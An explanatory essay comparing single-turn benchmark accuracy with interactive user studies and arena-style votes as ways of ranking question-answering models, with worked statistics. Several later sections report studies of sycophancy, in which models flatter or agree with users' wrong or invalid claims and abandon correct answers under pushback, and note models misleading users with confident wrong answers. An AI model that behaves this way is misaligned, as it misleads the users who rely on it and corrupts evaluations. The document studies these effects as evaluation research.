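# Why single-turn accuracy and interactive performance can rank question-answering models differently

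## Two ways to score a question-answering model

A question-answering model is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Nearly all current ones are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers and buyers compare these models by their scores, which evaluators produce in two main ways. An evaluator can ask each model a fixed list of questions and count the correct answers, or give the questions to people, let them consult the model in conversation, and record how well they do. Testing with people costs far more, so most published scores come from fixed lists. The two methods can rank different models first.

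Single-turn accuracy here means the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly when it gets each whole question once and no user takes part. Interactive performance means any score for an exchange between a user and a model, such as the accuracy of the user's answer, the effort the user spent or the rating the user gave. Some experiments put the same questions to the model by itself ("model alone") and to a person who consults it ("user with model").

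*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) divides question-answering systems into three types, following Bernardi and Kirschner (2010). A single-turn system returns one answer and stops. A contextual system also accepts follow-up questions that depend on earlier ones to make sense, for example because they say "she" where the first question had a name. An interactive system helps the user repair the question. If a search finds nothing, the system may propose dropping a condition, and if it finds too much, it may ask for another. But the survey found that evaluators scored most systems on the correctness of their answers, and often ignored the flow of the dialogue even in systems built for several turns.

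### The single-turn test

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one of its elementary questions, the model must pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500 to the nearest hundred. The answer is 559, which rounds to 600.

To test a model on this, a script sends it the full question with the four options and, usually, an instruction to reply with one letter. The script compares the reply with an answer key, records a 1 if it matches or a 0 if it doesn't, and averages these scores over all the questions. In *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual result as "the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items". Models can answer the same question differently each time, so careful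 evaluators ask each question several times, average the scores for each question, and then average across questions. If a model gets the rounding question right on 45 tries out of 50, its score for that question is 0.9.

The answer format affects how closely a model's score alone matches its score with users. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two models on 396 MMLU questions, 50 times each, in several formats. In one, the model saw five solved examples and had to reply with a single letter. In another, it got only the question and options and answered freely, and a second language model then identified the chosen option. The study also measured how accurately people answered the same questions with each model's help. The single-letter scores differed from these user-with-model scores by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. Letting the model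 write freely therefore removed about half of the gap, so a comparison that uses single-letter scores for the model alone will overstate the effect of users.

Single-turn tests are quick, anyone can repeat them, and marking them needs no judgement. NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot serve every purpose.

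### The interactive test

Chang and colleagues then turned the same questions into conversations. For their main study, they recruited 650 people through Prolific, a site that supplies paid study participants, and gave each person twelve questions plus an attention check. Participants answered three questions unaided. For the other nine, they chatted with an unnamed "AI Chatbot", which was either GPT-4o, then a strong model, or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some participants first tried each of these nine questions on their own, while others went straight to the chatbot. Participants could see the question and its options, but the model received only what they typed. They had to send at least one message per question and otherwise got no guidance on how to use the chatbot. The option they chose after the conversation was their final answer. The researchers marked it against the same key as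 before and paid a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

The design builds on *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), in which Lee, Srivastava and colleagues ran a smaller quiz of 30 MMLU questions with four models and found some rank reversals. Their software recorded an "interaction trace" that pairs each state of the screen with the user's next action, so researchers can count the user's queries or follow how the user reached an answer. Each of their 342 participants answered half of the questions with help from one model and half without. Participants were free to ignore the assistant when they had it, but they consulted it 86% of the time. Afterwards they rated it on five-point scales for fluency, helpfulness and ease of use.

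Both experiments told people what to ask about. In a pilot that came closer to ordinary use, NIST (2025) had people plan a meal or a trip, or look up a television series, and chat until they felt they had the information they needed. NIST calls this "field testing" and calls testing with a pre-defined set of prompts "model testing". Correctness is harder to judge in more natural conversations. A meal plan, for example, has no answer key, so the scores came from annotators who read the dialogues and from questionnaires the users filled in.

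Suppose a participant working on the rounding question in a chat window types only "does 547 round to 500?" and leaves out "nearest hundred". The model may reply that 547 rounds to 550, which is true to the nearest ten. The participant concludes that 547 is the odd one out and submits it. The final answer is wrong, although the model's reply was true and the same model might pick 559 every time it got the full question. Another participant asks which numbers round to 500 to the nearest hundred, reads that they run from 450 to 549, and picks 559 without the model ever receiving the four options. Neither outcome is possible in the single-turn test, because the evaluator, rather than a user, decides what to ask the model and how to read its reply.

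### Where a conversation can depart from the test

There are five points in an exchange at which this can happen, in this order:

1. The user words the question. People shorten, paraphrase or ask about something nearby. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about how many people wanted Nixon removed from office before he resigned, which a user might turn into a query about Nixon's approval rating after Watergate. The new wording may be underspecified, which means that it leaves out facts needed to answer it, or ambiguous, which means that it has more than one reasonable reading, each with its own answer.
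2. The model answers or asks. Given "does 547 round to 500?", it can pick a reading, or it can put a clarifying question to the user: to the nearest ten or the nearest hundred? A script that looks for a letter gives no credit for that.
3. Later turns follow. The user can supply the missing fact, object to the reply or try a different approach, and the model may have to put together pieces that arrived at different times. How much it has to work with depends partly on the software. In the quiz that Lee and colleagues ran, each query went to the model by itself, without the earlier ones.
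4. The user settles on a final answer, which may copy the model's, overrule it or rest on a misreading of it.
5. The evaluator chooses what to score: the final answer, the number of queries, the user's rating, or a rating by someone who only reads the transcript. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) calls that last option static evaluation and describes it as cheaper than having the rater hold the conversation, but probably less reliable.

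Chang and colleagues counted how many conversations matched the benchmark at the first four of these points. A conversation qualified if the user's first real message was a near-exact copy of the question, the model replied with an answer, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations qualified. A language model did the labelling, so the figure is approximate, but the true share is unlikely to be a large majority.

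The choice of what to score can matter even when the conversations are the same. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a landing page that described its abilities fairly, too generously or too modestly. People who had read the generous page still had a better impression of their model after using it, but the quality of participants' work depended only on the model's actual abilities. Ranking the models by impressions could therefore produce a different order from ranking them by the quality of the work.

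### A drop in scores and a change of order

Suppose that scores fall once users take part. That alone says nothing about which model to prefer. Take three invented models and two invented outcomes, all in percent correct:

| Model | Alone | With users, outcome 1 | With users, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 58 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 50 |

In outcome 1, every model loses 30 points and the order stays the same. In outcome 2, the average loss is smaller, about 26 points, but A and B swap places. This is a rank reversal, meaning that one model scores above another on one measure and below it on the other. The size of the average loss does not show whether a reversal has occurred.

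A rank correlation expresses how closely two orderings agree, as a number from -1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The usual choice is Spearman's. psyTeachR's *Spearman Correlation*, a statistics tutorial, gives the formula for rankings without ties:

ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures. In outcome 2, the models rank 1, 2, 3 alone and 2, 1, 3 with users. The differences are -1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2, so ρ = 1 - (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. In outcome 1, every difference is zero, so ρ is 1 regardless of how the scores changed.

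Swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5 when there are three models, but only to about 0.99 when there are ten. With ten models, ρ can therefore be nearly perfect even when the top two have changed places, and a buyer may care only about those two. The coefficient also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. B leads A by three points in outcome 2, which could be noise in a real experiment, but a lead of thirty points would give the same ρ.

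A started 10 points ahead of B but lost 13 points more than B did, so it finished 3 behind. C lost the least of the three, but it made up only 2 of the 10 points between itself and B, and stayed last. An equal loss for all models, however large, would not change their order. Two models switch places only if the difference in how much they lose or gain in conversation exceeds the gap they started with.

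The models that Chang and colleagues tested did differ in this way. Users with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. Users with Llama-3.1-8B were less accurate than the model alone on 39% and more accurate on 44%, so accuracy mostly fell in conversation with the stronger model but not with the weaker one. GPT-4o led by 25 points in the free-text test, but by only 9 among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who had first tried the question themselves. Its lead shrank by 16 to 20 points, but it still ranked first because it had started so far ahead. The same shift would have reversed the ranking of two models that started 10 points apart.

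All of this holds the questions constant. In ordinary use, people decide what to ask next, and a good reply can encourage them to ask for something harder. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example in which models draft emails and a usable draft counts as a success. On routine emails, the current model and a new one both succeed 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are far more often excellent. On difficult emails, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the current one 30%. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get a draft that is only usable return with another routine one, and those whose draft is unusable leave. In the second round, the new model gets eight difficult requests for every routine one, while the current model gets eight routine requests for every difficult one. Over both rounds, the new model succeeds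 about 81% of the time and the current one about 87%, even though the new model does at least as well on each kind of email.

Li splits such a result into two parts. On the mix of second-round requests that the current model attracts, the new model would score 4.4 points higher. But the new model attracts a harder mix, which lowers its score by 15.6 points and leaves it 11.1 points behind in that round. The order flips exactly when the shift in requests lowers the better model's score by more than its advantage on the common mix. Li notes that in many situations this does not happen and the two rankings agree. When it does happen, I would not call the new model worse for users, since it lost points by getting harder requests.

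## Correctness, effort and the user's own rating

In Li's email example, the two models tied on routine emails because any usable draft counted as a success. An evaluator who counted only excellent drafts would have put the new model far ahead. The ranking of question-answering models can also change depending on whether the evaluator measures the correctness of the user's final answer, the user's effort or the user's rating.

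### What an evaluator can measure

The quiz that Lee and colleagues ran was one of five tasks in a larger framework, Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation (HALIE). It sorts measures by three distinctions:

- Output or process. The output is what exists at the end, such as the option the user submits. The process is everything that led up to it, including the user's queries and corrections.
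- Third party or first person. A third party takes no part in the conversation, and can be an annotator or a script with an answer key. The first person is the user.
- Quality or preference. Quality is how good something is by some standard, and preference is how much a person likes it. A reader can think a story well written and still not enjoy it.

Combining these gives eight kinds of measure. Single-turn accuracy covers only one, output quality as judged by a third party. The quiz covered four more. The number of queries measured the process from a third-party perspective, and users' ratings of fluency, helpfulness and ease were first-person measures.

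Effort is harder to interpret than accuracy, because the evaluator has to decide what the user wanted. In the quiz, Lee and colleagues treated a low number of queries as good, since each one takes time. In a crossword experiment, they took a high number as a sign of enjoyment, because people do crosswords partly for fun. Even in serious work, a short conversation could mean that the model had solved the problem or that the user had given up on it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), people proved theorems with a model's help and rated each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. They tended to stop after a reply they rated above 4 on both scales, or below 2 on both.

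### The 2022 quiz

The four models in the quiz date from the GPT-3 period, before ChatGPT, and are far weaker than current ones. OpenAI had trained TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage to follow instructions. Davinci, also from OpenAI, and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, had no such training and tended simply to continue whatever text the user typed. The questions came from five subjects, six from each: global facts, nutrition, US foreign policy, college chemistry and a miscellany. These are the averages for the questions on which participants had a model to consult:

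| Model | User accuracy (%) | Queries per question | Minutes per question | Ease (out of 5) | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69 | 1.78 | 1.36 | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| Jumbo | 54 | 2.32 | 1.67 | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52 | 2.57 | 1.77 | 4.09 | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48 | 2.66 | 2.09 | 3.73 | 3.52 |

TextDavinci came first of the four models on every measure. The other three rank in the same order on accuracy, queries and time, but in a different order on users' helpfulness ratings. Jumbo was second for accuracy but last for helpfulness, and the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.4.

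Some of that disagreement may be noise. The accuracy figures have standard errors of almost 3 points, so the order of the lower three models is uncertain. But the gap in helpfulness between TextBabbage and Jumbo is about three times its standard error. The safest reading is that people did about equally well with these two models but found Jumbo clearly less helpful. Fluency may have affected the helpfulness ratings, even though the question asked users to leave it aside. Users rated TextBabbage 3.84 for fluency and Jumbo 3.17.

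Lee and colleagues also report that some models' quiz rankings reversed when people used them, but only within single topics. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models alone, yet its users were the most accurate, tied with those of TextDavinci. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate alone and Jumbo the least, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues suggest that users may have been getting something other than direct answers from the models, such as relevant background facts.

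Each subject had only six questions, so this evidence is weak. When the models answered alone, they used a setting that removes randomness, so a single question moved a model's score in a subject by 17 points. Lee and colleagues describe such cases as "in the minority". These cases show that a reversal can happen, but there are far too few of them to estimate how often it does.

Users also got better at asking. As the quiz went on, they phrased fewer of their queries as questions and copied the quiz question word for word less often. They included the answer options more often, especially with TextBabbage. One user reported that Davinci did better with the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", than with a question about what causes cancer, which makes sense for a model that continues text. But each person used a model for only five questions, which left little time to discover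 this. Davinci's low scores may therefore partly reflect its users' inexperience, and people who had used it for a month might have ranked the models differently.

### When help seems greater than it was

Lee and colleagues found a larger gap between ratings and results in the crossword experiment. They asked 350 people to spend at least half an hour on one of five puzzles, and each person could use one of the same four models in a chat window. People with TextBabbage filled in the fewest letters correctly, 47% against 55% with Davinci and 56% with Jumbo. But they rated its helpfulness at 2.27 out of 5, slightly above Jumbo's 2.20 and well above Davinci's 1.92. TextBabbage was also rated easier and more enjoyable to use than the other two.

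TextDavinci got the highest helpfulness ratings on all five puzzles, but it significantly raised the share of correct letters on only one. On another puzzle, people who had it did significantly worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the two instruction-trained models misled people by giving wrong answers in clear, confident sentences. For example, TextBabbage answered that the United States won the 2018 World Cup. People can catch some wrong answers in a crossword because they often clash with the crossing letters, but a multiple-choice quiz has no such check.

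In a third task, crowd workers corrected news summaries drafted by the models, and other people who hadn't worked on the drafts judged a sample of them. These outside judges found 89% of TextBabbage's drafts consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. But the crowd workers changed TextBabbage's drafts the most and TextDavinci's the least, and rated TextDavinci more helpful. TextBabbage had copied long stretches of the articles, which kept its drafts faithful but apparently left the workers with more to edit.

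These gaps do not always appear. In the mathematics study, correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.83 across 261 rated exchanges with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The participants ranged from undergraduates to professors and did not know which model they were using. They most often preferred GPT-4, which was also the most capable of the three.

In one exception, a participant gave a GPT-4 reply 2 for correctness, because it contained several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a valid proof and named the theorem the proof needed. Other replies got full marks for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, for example because they were too long. An expert who can repair a flawed proof may reasonably prefer it to a correct but tedious one.

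Users don't always spot the flaw. Collins and colleagues asked participants beforehand how confident they were of solving each problem unaided, and found that some with low confidence rated incorrect replies as completely correct. The same person rated both correctness and helpfulness, so a mistake they overlooked could raise both ratings. The correlation of 0.83 is therefore between helpfulness and perceived correctness, and the correlation with actual correctness may have been weaker.

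### How votes become a rating

Many of the best-known user ratings come from websites where people compare two models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena does this. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

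Hiding the models' names matters because reputation affects ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people's impressions of a model changed according to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The quality of the work they produced did not predict the change. This result probably understates the role of quality, because a language model scored the work and agreed only weakly with human judges, who agreed just as weakly with one another. But the effect of expectations is clear enough that a vote with the names visible would partly measure reputation.

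To turn votes into a ranking, these sites usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor a single score. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes and B wins 36. The odds in A's favour are 64/36, or 1.78, and the difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, 0.58. Leaderboards stretch the scale to make it easier to read. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses a version in which the average model has 1000 points and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, A leads B by 100 points.

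The size of the lead also depends on how ties are counted. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) counts a tie as half a win for each side, while Zilinskas and colleagues leave ties out. If A had 54 wins, 26 losses and 20 ties, counting ties as half-wins would again give a lead of 100 points, but leaving them out would give 127.

With many models, a computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models' ratings can then be compared even if the two were never paired. If A beats B at odds of 1.78 and B beats C at odds of 2, the formula predicts that A beats C at odds of 3.56, or 78% of votes. This assumes that one number can describe each model against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena votes do not fully fit that assumption, particularly when the two models are closely related.

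The calculation does not take correctness into account. If both answers are wrong, the model whose answer the visitor prefers still gains a win, just as it would for a correct answer. The votes also involve less conversation than the format suggests. On Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs, 89% of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed came after a single user message. Such a vote is the user's own rating, but it usually concerns one reply.

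### Length, style and agreement

Voters tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers. Analysts estimate the size of this effect by adding the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. They can then check whether, for example, the answer with more bold text wins more often than the two models' scores would predict.

Zilinskas and colleagues did this for about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. For a model facing an otherwise equal opponent, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, which is worth about 30 rating points. When the analysis also included length and vocabulary, the figure for bold fell to 11%, since long answers tend to contain more bold text. Greater length was associated with 8% higher odds, and a more varied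 vocabulary with 17%.

These advantages are small in any one vote, but a model that formats heavily has them in vote after vote. Ratings adjusted for formatting alone had a 0.985 correlation with the originals, but Mistral Large dropped from 3rd to 24th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The live leaderboard has its own style adjustment, and in July 2026 turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

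It isn't obvious which setting is right. If people vote for bold text because it catches the eye, the adjustment removes a bias. But a clear layout can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete, in which case the adjustment removes part of what made the answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that votes alone can't settle this, and that the adjusted ranking did not agree better with tests of capability. An experiment that shows people identical content with and without the formatting would help.

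More bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning in votes cast after one message, but only 7% higher odds in votes cast after several. Perhaps formatting matters less once people have seen how a model handles a follow-up. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or standards.

The estimated effect of length also varies between sets of votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), it was more than twice as large in one stage of voting as in another, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The paper adjusts its main ratings for style, as Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has done by default since May 2025.

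A style adjustment does not correct for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. People often like sycophantic replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated their quality about 9% higher than that of other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

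Users' preference for agreeable answers is weaker in ordinary votes than in such experiments, which make the models differ on purpose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user's claims. In 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20%, and in the rest the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of this preference is harmless, because the user was often right. On valid factual claims, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 14 points.

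But on invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the margin was 23 points. The same kind of claim had a margin of -2 points in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements from annotators in five countries. Whether voters reward misplaced agreement seems to depend on who votes, what they vote on and how the question is put to them, so a ranking from one site may not carry over to another.

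*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows how far approval and accuracy can diverge. The experiment used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One version's instructions put accuracy before agreement, one version had no special instructions, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly agreeable. All four scored between 53% and 54% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a single-turn test could hardly distinguish them.

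Naveed and Fain then had the versions answer questions while a scripted user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accurate version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the one without special instructions with 60%, and the two agreeable ones with 45% and 9%. Finally, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one version. They rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction.

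This does not show that people preferred wrong answers, because they discussed matters of opinion and the accuracy scores came from other questions. The accurate version may also have sounded less warm, which would lower its ratings regardless of content. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the agreeable versions and the one without special instructions, so extra flattery did not measurably raise ratings. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) similarly finds that people welcome enthusiasm from a model but dislike excessive deference.

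### Whether preference counts as performance

The best argument for counting preference is that many questions have no answer key. When *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations, only 12 responses contained factual claims. Most of the rest concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions. If someone asks which city to visit, they are probably the best judge of the reply. Users also know things that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether they understood an explanation or had time to read it. Their votes also aren't random. In *Search Arena* (2025), experts agreed with the user in 68% of a sample of votes without ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

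However, users can only rate what they notice. Of the 12 responses with factual claims, 9 contained at least one error, and in two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. A user who submits a wrong answer because the model misled them will often still believe that answer when they rate the model, and may give it full marks.

Outside raters can also miss failures. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. Their ratings of satisfaction, clarity and helpfulness had almost no correlation with whether the agent had completed the task. Some transcripts had been deliberately made worse, and among these, the ones that broke off midway got the highest rating, 4.6 out of 7. The raters only read the conversations, and users who needed the task done would presumably have given lower ratings.

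When a question has a right answer, the user's accuracy should come first, and preference is most useful for choosing between models with which users are equally accurate. This matters in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026), in which 112 people answered nine questions about a flight manual of over 400 pages, using an assistant that looked up passages in it. The assistant ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

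People were significantly more accurate with the medium model than with the small one, and about as accurate as with the large one. But they gave the medium model the lowest overall rating, 4.4, against 7.0 for the small model and 7.7 for the large one. The medium model's rating was significantly different only from the large model's, so users may not have preferred the small model to the medium one. Froma and colleagues did not tell participants which of their answers were correct. Still, an organisation that went by the ratings alone could easily have bought the small model, with which people made more mistakes than with the medium one. Since people were about equally accurate with the medium and large models, their preference for the large one is a good reason to choose it if the organisation can afford to run it.

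## When users put the question in their own words

A user may send the model a paraphrase, a fragment or a related question instead of the full question. The model's score with users can then differ from its single-turn score because it is answering different questions.

Of the 396 questions that Chang and colleagues used, 228 cover elementary, high school and college mathematics, 84 cover physics, and 84 ask for moral judgements on short scenarios. Their dataset, ChatBench, holds 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilots that they left out of their main analysis.

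Participants had to type their messages because the researchers had disabled copying of the question text. This made it harder to paste questions into other tools and prevented conversations that consisted only of a pasted question. The researchers also argued that people with a question of their own usually have it in their heads, not in text they can copy. That is reasonable for many everyday questions, but less so for a student with a worksheet open in another window. For users who paste their questions, the free-text test is a good approximation of how they use the model.

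The effect of conversation is clearest when the model's scores alone are compared with users' scores on each question. The correlation was only 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot ("direct-to-AI") and 0.46 for those who first tried the question themselves ("answer-first"). It would be higher if conversation made little difference, because users would then do well on the questions the model gets right alone and badly on the others.

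Part of that shortfall is noise, because only a handful of people answered each question with a given model. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated as many answers to each question as real users had given, each with a chance of being right equal to the model's free-text accuracy. Over 100 repetitions, the correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, so noise explains only a small part of the gap. With real users, adding people's unaided accuracy on each question to the prediction raised the correlation to 0.63 for direct-to-AI and 0.55 for answer-first, which still leaves much unexplained.

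These correlations compare scores question by question, so they can be low even when the models' ranking stays the same. Each model can do better with users on some questions and worse on others without changing the order of the average scores.

### What the answer format changes

The table gives the percentage of correct answers by subject, with GPT-4o first and Llama-3.1-8B second. The "unaided" column gives the scores of each model's users on questions they answered without the model.

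| Subject | Alone, single letter | Alone, free text | Unaided | Direct-to-AI | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 74 / 43 | 99 / 88 | 78 / 81 | 92 / 86 | 90 / 90 |
| High school mathematics | 49 / 30 | 85 / 64 | 41 / 45 | 70 / 62 | 73 / 64 |
| College mathematics | 44 / 30 | 73 / 41 | 28 / 40 | 52 / 46 | 52 / 48 |
| Physics | 96 / 57 | 97 / 62 | 55 / 46 | 84 / 67 | 84 / 73 |
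| Moral scenarios | 80 / 31 | 72 / 49 | 73 / 79 | 79 / 72 | 78 / 74 |

Free-text scores are closer to users' accuracy than single-letter scores are, mainly because of mathematics, where a model that must reply with one letter cannot write out its working first. Llama-3.1-8B got 43% of the elementary mathematics questions right when limited to a single letter and 88% when it could write freely. The format made almost no difference to GPT-4o in physics, and GPT-4o did better with a single letter on moral scenarios.

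The answer format can even determine whether users seem to raise or lower a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed ChatBench and reported that GPT-4o alone scored 71% and Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 39%. With users, this 32-point lead shrank to about six points, and people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. But 71% and 39% are the single-letter scores, averaged over all 396 questions. The corresponding free-text scores are about 87% and 64%. People with GPT-4o reached about 78%, which is 7 points above the model's single-letter score but 9 points below its free-text score. The free-text comparison, in which users lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, is fairer because chatbots normally write out their reasoning.

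Both of ChatBench's tests of the models alone still include the answer options, which many users leave out. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues gave 17 models the questions without the options and had another language model check each reply against the correct answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models. The models' ranking also changed. Some models built for chat, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro.

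Answer options help models partly because they contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. A model that is good at using such clues loses more accuracy when the options are removed.

A question can also depend on its answer options, as in "which of these could not be the number before rounding?" Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the questions because they were too vague without their options or had several correct answers. A user who leaves out the options may therefore be asking a question with no single right answer.

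The ranking does not always change with the format. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on one day's news questions both with and without answer options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The models ranked identically in both formats.

### Why GPT-4o's lead shrank

GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-8B was smaller in every subject when users interacted with the models, but Llama-3.1-8B didn't overtake it in any subject under either condition. The gap was smallest in elementary mathematics in the answer-first condition, where users of both models scored 90%.

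Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's lead shrank because its direct-to-AI users scored about 10 points below the model alone, while Llama-3.1-8B's users scored about 6 points above theirs. Most of the Llama users' gain came from moral scenarios, where the model got 49% alone and its users got 72%. In the other four subjects, Llama's users scored within 5 points of the model and GPT-4o's users scored 7 to 21 points below theirs, so the lead shrank there almost entirely because GPT-4o's users did worse than GPT-4o.

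On moral scenarios, the people given Llama-3.1-8B got 79% right without it. Using the model did not improve their score, and they did much better than the model alone, most likely because they trusted their own judgement. The combined score of a user and a model always reflects what the user already knew, which brings the scores of different models closer together.

Chance may also have helped Llama-3.1-8B slightly. The people who got it were more accurate unaided in four of the five subjects, and by about 3 points on average. After adjusting for people's ability and question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised accuracy by 24 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 16, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

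### Where correct answers got lost

To see how users ended up with wrong answers, Chang and colleagues took the questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. They then examined the conversations in which a user with that model still got the question wrong:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | over 300 | 116 |
| Model gave the correct answer | 36% | 23% |
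| Model gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| Model gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| User's first real message was not a near-exact copy of the question | 69% | 58% |

In most of these conversations, the user never saw the correct answer. Chance can explain few of these cases, because a model that answers a question correctly 50 times out of 50 will rarely get it wrong, so something about the conversation must have changed what the model did. The researchers found that users often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

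One of the study's example questions shows how this can happen. A bag holds 4 red and 6 blue marbles, someone draws two without putting the first one back, and the task is to find the probability that both are the same colour. The correct option is 7/15, or about 0.47. If a user forgets to mention that the first marble stays out, the model may assume that it goes back in and answer 0.52. That isn't among the options, so the user may wrongly pick 8/15, which is about 0.53. Another user may ask only for the chance of drawing a red marble. The model correctly replies that it is 4 in 10, but this reply counts as "no clear answer".

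The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only 34% of all conversations matched the benchmark from start to finish, so up to 66% may have started with something other than a near-exact copy. Reworded questions could therefore have been almost as common in successful conversations as in failed ones. Comparing successful and failed conversations about the same question would give a better estimate of the harm from rewording.

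Conversations also sometimes ended with the user submitting the correct answer to a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. Chang and colleagues found that the model had given the correct answer at some point in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama-3.1-8B, so the user's wording or follow-up messages may have helped it. In about 10%, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and later reached the right one. Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes themselves, more often with Llama-3.1-8B, which made more mistakes. Some of the correct submissions will have been lucky guesses, since there were only four options.

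Overall, the models helped far more than they harmed. In the answer-first condition, people changed 54% of their initially wrong answers to right ones after the conversation, and 10% of their initially right answers to wrong ones.

### A smaller lead without a reversal

A lead can shrink even if users affect both models in exactly the same way. Let s be a model's accuracy on the full question, m the share of its correct answers that get lost in conversation, and r the share of the remaining cases in which the user still finds the right answer. The user's accuracy is then

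s(1 - m) + r(1 - s(1 - m)) = r + (1 - r)(1 - m)s

Suppose that m is 35% and r is 45% for both models. GPT-4o averaged about 85% alone, which drops to 55% when it loses 35% of its correct answers. Users then reach the right answer in 45% of the remaining cases, which brings them to 75%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 61% alone, which drops to 40%, and its users end at 67%. Direct-to-AI users did average 75% and 67%, but I chose the rates to fit those averages, so the match is not evidence for them. The example does show that GPT-4o's lead could have shrunk by almost two thirds even if users' wording made both models lose the same share of correct answers.

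The formula multiplies the lead by (1 - r)(1 - m), which is never negative, so if both models have the same r and m, the lead can shrink to zero but can't reverse. For the order to change, the leading model must lose a larger share of its correct answers than the other model, or its users must rescue a smaller share of its failures.

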